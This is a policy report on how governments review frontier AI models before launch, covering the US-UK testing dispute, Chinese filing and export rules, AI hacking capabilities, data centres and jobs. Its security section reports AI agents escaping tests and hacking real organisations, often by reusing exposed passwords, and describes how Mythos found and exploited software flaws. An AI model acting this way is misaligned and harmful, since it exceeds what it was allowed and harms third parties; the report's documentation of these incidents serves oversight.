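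On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment.

#### Were the reasons good ones?

A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", and pointed out that the developers were American companies.

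The security argument has some merit for models that find software flaws, but it is weaker for UK AISI than for most recipients. The institute belongs to a close ally and had already tested Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested Fable 5 and Sol before their release, so a long-standing policy of keeping models from British testers seems unlikely, unless American officials had quietly tested both models first.

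The timing was also odd. Kelly identifies the new models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22, two days before the news broke. Keeping a model from government testers protects very little once customers can use it. If UK AISI had not seen the three models by then, it had missed the chance to get weak safeguards fixed before launch.

#### Did the US framework require it?

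The public evidence doesn't settle this, because Conner's question about sharing models with foreign governments remains unanswered while the framework is secret. The official referred to a policy, which suggests that some rule or habit was behind the request. But the administration dropped the request within three weeks without announcing a change to the framework, so officials probably had discretion over it.

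#### How the dispute ended

The Telegraph reported the US reversal on October 11. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on October 12 that testing before release would continue. He was "very confident" of access to the latest models, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). Asked whether the deal would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

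The caution was justified, because Britain got back an informal permission that Washington can withdraw again. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in the country. That would help with a general release, but not when a company offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

Britain's best protection may be that its testers are useful to the Americans, as they were when they found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain also wants frontier models for its own defence. In the same October speech, Narayan set up a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks, after two pilot projects using frontier AI found more than 1,000 possible weak spots.

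### China

China regulates public AI services more than the models behind them. Interim measures in force since August 2023 apply to generative AI services for the public in China. If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The phrase is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a simpler registration with the local office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

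By October 31, 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the regulator's count in 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They completed 133 of the filings in September and October, more than two a day. At that rate, officials can hardly test each service with the kind of expert attack that UK AISI mounted on Sol. Since November 9, companies have used a single website for generative AI filings and several other kinds, as 国家网信办's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026) announced.

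#### What the tests measure

A trade guide, ITBear科技资讯's *大模型规模化落地加速，2026年企业算法与大模型备案全流程指南* (2026), lists what a filing covers, including the model's architecture, the sources and quality of its training data, the safety of its content, a set of test questions and a list of blocked keywords.

The detailed requirements come from TC260-003, a 2024 document by China's cybersecurity standards committee that became the basis of a national standard in 2025. It lists 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion of state power to discrimination and the theft of business secrets. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions that cover all of them. In a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

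Because China publishes its pass mark, companies there know in advance what score they need, an advantage American companies lack. The measurement is also precise. With 1,000 questions and a pass rate of 90%, the standard error is just under one percentage point, compared with about 14 for Sol's ten attempts at taking over a simulated company network. But a chatbot could answer all 1,000 questions impeccably and still be able to take over a real network, so the Chinese tests, though good for checking content, are a poor way to find the abilities that worry American and British officials.

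The 2023 measures set no deadline for a decision on a filing, and Chinese compliance advisers commonly quote three to six months. That is far longer than any launch delay the US government is known to have caused in 2026.

#### What happens after filing

In 2026, China's Ministry of Public Security inspected models and services that had already gone through filing or registration, and it criticized how companies treat the procedure. 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reports its conclusions, published on December 6. The ministry found that most operators concentrated on reducing wrong output and could not show that they controlled how people used the output or where the data went. Some had bought security equipment and never used it. The ministry said that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe.

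The ministry also warned that a company can't rely on the filing for the model underlying its service. The company has to complete its own registration and security assessment. The lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026) point out in *企业AI备案了吗？* that companies often underestimate this requirement when they add a bought-in model to customer service or marketing.

Leading Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety results for specific models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies had released since 2021. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of the models had a published safety result of their own, and only nine had one by launch. This count measures openness better than it measures safety. The companies may have tested many more models in private, and the filing rules require at least some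 tests. The count also gives a minor release the same weight as a flagship model.

#### Open-weight models

Many leading Chinese models have open weights, and filing does little to control them. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, and they don't mention the publication of parameters. A laboratory can therefore publish a model's weights online without filing. The filing duty begins when the laboratory or another company uses the model to offer a public service in China, and by then the weights may already have been widely downloaded.

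In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts had warned regulation might soon change because models such as GLM-5.2 were rapidly catching up with the frontier. That month, Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as the concerns, so the benchmark may also miss the most dangerous abilities.

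#### The draft export rules

China came closer to regulating dangerous capabilities on October 16, when two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) invited comments until November 15. Since October 16, companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies, including sales, licences for use abroad and transfers to foreign owners.

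China's draft revision of its export-control catalogue would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, according to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Exporting technology for finding software flaws with AI would require a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure.

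The aim resembles that of the Fable order, but Beijing doesn't share the US Commerce Department's view that remote access can be an export. China's commerce ministry said a company can let foreigners use a restricted Chinese model through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) without exporting the model's technology. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export.

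The draft is also lenient on open-weight releases, although Shen's analysts had warned of a tightening. It does not cover technology that is already open source or described in academic papers, and a company applying to open-source restricted AI technology would get a licence automatically and almost immediately.

In its answers, the ministry doesn't explain where restricted technology ends and banned malicious-code technology begins. This makes it difficult to classify a general-purpose model that is very good at both finding flaws and writing attack code. Its developer could publish the parameters almost at once if officials treated the model as restricted, but presumably couldn't publish them at all if they treated it as banned.

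### Germany, the Paris Call and the United Nations

Germany is adding its own AI institute. The institute could contribute expertise, but under the AI Act only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Frontier review therefore avoids some national delays. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for AI supervision.

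On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promise to share alerts is probably the more useful one, since European officials learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog.

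On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Oversight will be the hardest part to agree on. Two months earlier, the White House had objected even to Britain testing American models before US officials did.

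### The four systems compared

| | Legal basis | When officials look | Subject of review | Power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, which is binding | Notice of the model around the time of training, and a report by launch; inspection before release is legally uncertain | Systemic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control | No approval needed, but the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
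| United Kingdom | Agreements with developers | Before release, if the developer gives access | Hacking, biology and chemistry, loss of control, safeguards | None |
| China | Interim measures of 2023, which are binding | Before a public service opens | Mostly content and training data | A service that needs to file can't open without doing so; the measures don't cover publishing parameters |
| United States | June 2026 order, which is voluntary | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Hacking ability under the order; CAISI's separate agreements are broader | None under the order; the Fable order relied on export controls |

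## Why do security, infrastructure and jobs draw governments into model launches?

Of security, infrastructure and jobs, only security is publicly known to have delayed a model launch. In 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 because of what they could do to computer systems, and developers held back other models for similar reasons. Data centres have caused local opposition and led to bills to stop their construction, while fear of unemployment has led to proposals that companies report AI-related layoffs. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would connect all three concerns. It would stop the construction of AI data centres until the law requires federal approval of AI products before release.

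### What could Mythos Preview do?

To break into a system, a hacker usually has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Earlier models were fairly good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits, while Claude Mythos Preview was good at both.

Anthropic's researchers compared how well two Claude models could exploit flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

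They also used Mythos to search for unknown flaws. They gave it a program's source code on a computer cut off from the internet, along with a prompt of about a paragraph telling it to find a security problem. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of the ranges that the receiving computer has not yet confirmed. The code checked the end of a confirmed range but not its start. An attacker could send an invalid starting number that made OpenBSD delete the only entry in the list and then try to attach a new entry to the deleted one. This would crash the machine, and the attacker could do it repeatedly.

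The search that found this flaw took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning. This may be the most worrying result for governments, because it means an attacker needs less skill.

Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a developer can't easily avoid this ability by choosing not to train for it, and any sufficiently good programming model may need a security review.

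### How large was the jump?

Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound impressive, and it couldn't publish details of the flaws it had found because more than 99% were still unpatched in April. The best outside assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, which combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. Most of the tests measure exploit writing. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

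Epoch AI was less sure when it came to finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with similar funding. In curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI tools.

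The jump was real, but clearest in writing exploits. That skill also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and spares people from checking false alarms.

Later models have made the size of the April jump less important. On December 1, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Successful runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168.

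The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than planned. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised on the design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but thought it possible, perhaps probable, that the latest models could break into some British company networks.

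### Why give defenders a head start?

Early access is meant to let companies fix their software before criminals have an equally good tool. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they have from earlier testing software, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, urged policymakers to treat Mythos and its successors as a national security risk that needs urgent action.

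Dave Chismon of the NCSC said defenders are behind because they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal loses little if an attack fails, but a hospital that lets an AI change its systems automatically could shut down its own wards.

A head start of a few weeks is too short to finish repairing software flaws. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, details of a flaw can stay private for up to 135 days after the company reports it. For a flaw reported on April 7, the day of the Mythos announcement, that period ended on August 20, ten weeks after the public launch of Fable 5. Software makers have to write a fix, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Attackers can discover the flaw by studying what the fix changed. Early access therefore helps most with software that a few large companies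 can update automatically, and least with old equipment in a local waterworks.

### Did attacks increase in 2026?

AI is changing cyberattacks, though later than officials expected. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual report on November 3, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited those flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

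Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses, and the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using software originally built for security testing, above all Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. These programs are fast and exhaustive, but noisy and fairly easy to detect.

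On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local bodies. The FBI didn't name the attackers or the agencies targeted. Neither warning included a count, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from more attacks rather than better detection of AI.

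These attacks are weaker evidence for reviewing launches than they first appear. According to the NCSC, the attackers mostly combined their software with cheap open models or bought access to models from illegal resellers. The US framework excludes open-weight models, and a review before launch can't stop someone reselling an account afterwards. The NCSC also believes basic precautions would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

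Review can still give an early warning. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, so the NCSC expects them to gain abilities like Astra's during 2027. Testing a closed model today shows officials roughly what criminals will be able to download next year, which is a reason to test early even if officials never block a launch.

### Biological weapons and disobedient agents

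Concern about biological misuse predates Mythos. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. No government is publicly known to have delayed a launch over biological risk alone. Staged release is less useful against this risk because early access gives software makers time to fix flaws but doesn't let hospitals make patients immune to a new virus. Governments and developers therefore rely more on lasting safeguards, checks on who may use a model without those safeguards, and screening by companies that sell DNA.

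Another security concern is that a model may attack someone without being asked. The best-known case in the summer of 2026 was the break-in at Hugging Face. On July 31 Anthropic said that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organisations (ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026)). In September, Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies during testing. A Meta model also reached real systems.

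In most of these cases, the models got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. The incidents therefore show models going further than they should have and developers failing to contain them, more than they show exceptional hacking skill.

Government testing carries the same danger. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during UK AISI's own tests. An agency that asks for early access to dangerous models has to contain them at least as well as the companies do.

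OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of unauthorised behaviour, though no government ordered it to. The accidents happened during testing, so demands for oversight have shifted to an earlier stage. This is one reason the California bills of December would put evaluators inside companies.

### How do data centres enter the argument?

Frontier models run in data centres, which use a lot of electricity. In a December 2024 report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Data centres can raise household bills. A utility that builds new power lines and plants for a data centre may spread the cost across all its customers, and the extra demand can raise the wholesale price of power.

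PJM runs the power grid in all or part of 13 states, mostly in the east, and holds auctions to make sure enough power stations will be available. Its independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of a single auction. Residents near planned sites also object to noise and water use. By March 2026, at least 12 states and several municipalities had proposals to pause data centre construction, according to *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez Introduce Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026).

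None of this gives a government much reason to hold back a particular model. Most of the electricity for training has been used by the time a model is ready for review, and later consumption depends on how many people use the model. Delaying a launch might leave power use unchanged if customers kept using the previous model. The closest case to an infrastructure delay was the White House's objection in April to adding more Mythos partners, which was partly about computing power but not electricity.

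#### The moratorium bill

On March 25, 2026, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose a moratorium on AI data centers. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", which is much broader than an energy measure. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, says the bill aims to protect workers, consumers and the environment.

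The Senate text, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, does ask for review before release. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws that met these conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity.
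- Policies prevent job displacement, and the wealth that AI companies generate is shared with the public.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs.
- Affected communities can approve or reject a data centre.

At least one of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so Congress could not end it just by meeting the other conditions.

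This is a demand for licensing that covers far more than the bills written for frontier models, because the bill doesn't define "artificial intelligence products" and the term could include a spam filter. But the bill would not set up the licensing system. It names no reviewing agency, test or deadline, and it wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model trained in an existing data centre. It uses permission to build new data centres as leverage, giving companies that need them a reason to want Congress to pass the other laws.

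The leverage would be weaker over companies that already own large data centres, because they could keep training models in them, while a newcomer couldn't build its first. The ban on upgrades might narrow that gap over time if a court counted installing newer chips in an existing building as an upgrade.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). Republicans controlled both chambers, so the bill had little chance of passing in this Congress.

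### What can limits on chips do that review can't?

A government can review a model only once it exists, but it can limit chips or data centers before then. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training takes 29 days with 100,000 chips. With 10,000, it takes more than nine months, and by then competitors will probably have a better model.

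The moratorium bill would apply at this stage. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need. If each chip takes 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, 20 megawatts could power about 14,000 chips, which would take around seven months to complete the same training run. The energy secretary would also have to publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre, including its energy and water use. From those reports, officials could tell roughly where large models could be trained.

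Chip limits also affect developers that would never volunteer for an American review. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is accurate, a chip rule could delay Moonshot's models by much longer than the 13 days GPT-5.6 spent in limited preview.

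Restricting chips is a crude way to control AI models. A shortage delays a model for medical research as much as a model that is good at hacking, and officials can't know in advance which they will delay. Developers can also learn to get more out of the chips they have.

The moratorium bill's export clause shows how broad such a measure can become. From the day of enactment, Commerce would have to ban exports of chips for AI use to any country without laws comparable to those the bill would require. Britain and the EU would probably fail this test because they don't require government approval before a model's release, and so would the United States, which hasn't passed such laws either.

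### Has AI reduced employment?

Company leaders have made the most alarming predictions about jobs, and the moratorium bill quotes several of them. Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. These predictions help explain why politicians want to act before a model capable of this is on the market.

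The evidence so far is much less dramatic. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This is consistent with AI taking over work, but other causes, such as an investment boom, can also make profits grow faster than wages.

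If companies were replacing workers with AI on a large scale and producing as much as before, output per hour should rise quickly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, which was at the low end of the range for the previous two years. So the productivity figures don't yet show mass replacement.

Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. The fall might have other causes, including higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies, though it persisted after the researchers allowed for shocks to individual firms. An economy-wide average could easily hide an effect of this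 size on one age group.

#### What do lawmakers and unions want?

The most modest demand is for better information about how AI affects jobs. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI. New York already asks employers to state on its mass layoff form whether automation contributed.

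These reports would be only as accurate as the companies' explanations. One company might blame AI for job cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales, and another might leave out AI's role to avoid bad publicity. The reports would also arrive months after a launch and wouldn't show which model was responsible.

Unions mostly want power over how employers use AI. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published an agenda that included collective bargaining over new technology, limits on harmful uses at work, and a role for workers in developing AI. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, have campaigned for laws requiring a human operator in self-driving trucks. Employers would have to follow such rules regardless of which model they used or when it was released.

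The moratorium bill comes closest to requiring a test of a model's effect on jobs before release. Its review would have to ensure that a product doesn't threaten the "well-being of working families", which an official could take to include their jobs. Ocasio-Cortez's office also lists "long-term economic and social stability" among the things that harmful products might threaten. But the Senate text deals with job displacement separately, as something for policy to prevent, and sets no number of lost jobs that would make a product unacceptable. As far as outsiders know, the US review framework does not cover employment.

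### Should a model review cover jobs and energy?

One argument against reviewing models for their effect on jobs before release is that testers can't measure it. They can test whether a model takes over a simulated network, but they can't use a simulated economy to count how many people it would put out of work, because that depends on prices, employers' decisions and how many new jobs appear. Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the same model would destroy a million jobs or create them.

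A short delay would also do little about jobs or electricity supply. Thirty extra days can be enough for a company to fix security flaws in a browser, but not to retrain an accountant or build a power station. Governments can address these problems without deciding which model may launch. Utility regulators can make data centres pay for their own power lines, and legislatures can change unemployment insurance or taxes.

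If officials working under a secret framework could also weigh jobs and energy, they would have a plausible reason to delay nearly any model, including one from a company the president disliked.

People who want a wider review can reply that governments have the most influence at launch. Once thousands of companies have reorganised their work around a model, governments are unlikely to withdraw it. If Suleyman's forecast is even partly right, the damage could also come faster than legislatures usually act. And it would be odd for the state to spend weeks examining a model's risks to corporate networks without also examining its effects on the people who work at those companies.

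This reply is a stronger argument for assessing labour effects before a launch than for blocking a model because of them. Developers already collect some of this information. OpenAI's GDPval, a test introduced in 2025, compares models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. A government could ask for such results during a review and pass them to its labour department, without making them a condition of release. High scores would show which occupations to watch months before the first layoff reports, though they wouldn't prove that layoffs were coming.

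Questions about energy use are hard to justify in a model review. A data centre needs planning permission and a grid connection years before anyone trains a particular model in it, and the people who decide on those can ask about its electricity use directly.

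## Who wants stricter review, who opposes it, and why?

Most people in the frontier AI debate now agree that someone outside the developer should examine the most capable models, but they disagree about who should do it, whether a bad result should stop a launch, and how much the public should see. Their positions do not closely follow party lines. Republican Senator Josh Hawley co-wrote one of the strictest testing bills in Congress, while a Republican president has promised never to "stifle" AI. Anthropic, whose models the government has restricted, is asking for more regulation than the administration wants.

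### Two camps around the president

Security officials at the NSA, the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director want to see a model before spies and criminals can use it, because defenders can get a head start only before launch.

Opponents of stricter review fear losing ground to China. Two of them advise Trump, according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). They are Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, who used to run the president's AI policy. In August Sacks said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He objected that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, and that China would not adopt the same constraints (Fortune, 2026).

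The worry about queues is reasonable because CAISI has a small budget. The claim about China is only partly right, because China's filing rules can delay a public chatbot for months but do little to control dangerous abilities.

Sacks accepts some uses of government power over models, and in June he defended the Fable order as a last resort. Opposing a permanent agency is consistent with supporting occasional intervention, and the administration has taken roughly this approach. For companies, though, it combines light rules with unpredictable enforcement.

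Trump has sided with each camp at different times. He called off the first version of the June order because of China, then signed a revised one. His Commerce Department issued the Fable order soon afterwards. By late September he was telling reporters that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026).

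### The September 29 meeting

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that by mid-September several AI executives were asking for regulation, but the federal government was not rushing to regulate. Amodei had called on the leading companies to slow down. After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Altman and Elon Musk also wanted development to wait until safety measures caught up.

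On September 29 Trump hosted the executives for lunch. The guests included Amodei, Musk, Huang, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The guests disagreed about the danger. Huang and Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

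The result was a voluntary accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of Musk's SpaceX) signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Each signatory promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord's text left open the possibility of later laws. Amodei was noticeably less enthusiastic than Trump, and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

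*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised them. Among the outside experts it quotes, Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

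#### What came of it

The White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the work. On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, and asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". This list is broader than the one in the June order.

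The task force includes people from both camps. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One vice chair, Scott Kupor, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in AI and campaigned against strict rules.

On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
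- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet.
- The task force's own 120 days end around February 12, 2027.

The auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan points out, and the pledges remain voluntary. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also suggests that each company will write its own, in which case a lax company could pass its audit easily. But the accord does address what went wrong at Hugging Face, which the hacking tests miss. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

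### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans have disagreed about AI regulation since at least 2025. That spring the House passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax bill, and on July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of the freeze wanted to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states. Many conservatives objected that Congress would be protecting large technology companies from state laws without passing federal rules to replace them.

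Republicans disagree about review. Hawley wants compulsory government tests, Obernolte prefers private verifiers, and Cruz and Thune have been negotiating a power to block models, which goes much further than anything Trump has publicly supported. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who is to the right of all of them on most subjects, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden, signed it too.

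Democrats mostly want a statute but disagree about how strong it should be. Trahan has accepted private verifiers, while Cantwell and Klobuchar want government experts to do more of the testing. The best argument for a statute is that a president can cancel a voluntary system, as Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule, or use an unwritten one to reward friends.

Greg Casar, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, want more than review. They argue that companies which warn of catastrophe and build anyway shouldn't be allowed to continue until the law catches up. That argument is hard to answer for anyone who takes the companies' warnings at face value, but a pause in one country would be practical only if that country had a large lead over foreign developers or an agreement with them. The US and China agreed in September to set up a channel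 for AI incidents, but Trump said days later that he saw no reason to cooperate further, "because we're leading".

### The companies

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's position has changed more than any other developer's, mostly toward stricter oversight. In June 2025, Amodei opposed the ten-year freeze on state laws as too blunt for such a fast-moving technology (Edwards, 2025, *In 10 years, all bets are off*). In January 2026, he told Axios that Congress should start by requiring companies to disclose their tests and the risks they found, according to Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei's Blunt Message to Congress* (2026). By June, Anthropic wrote that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and asked for a federal power to block models.

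Amodei supports stricter review because he thinks AI is advancing faster than governments can act. His June essay compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If he is right, a country that waits for proof of danger before writing a law will pass it several generations of models too late.

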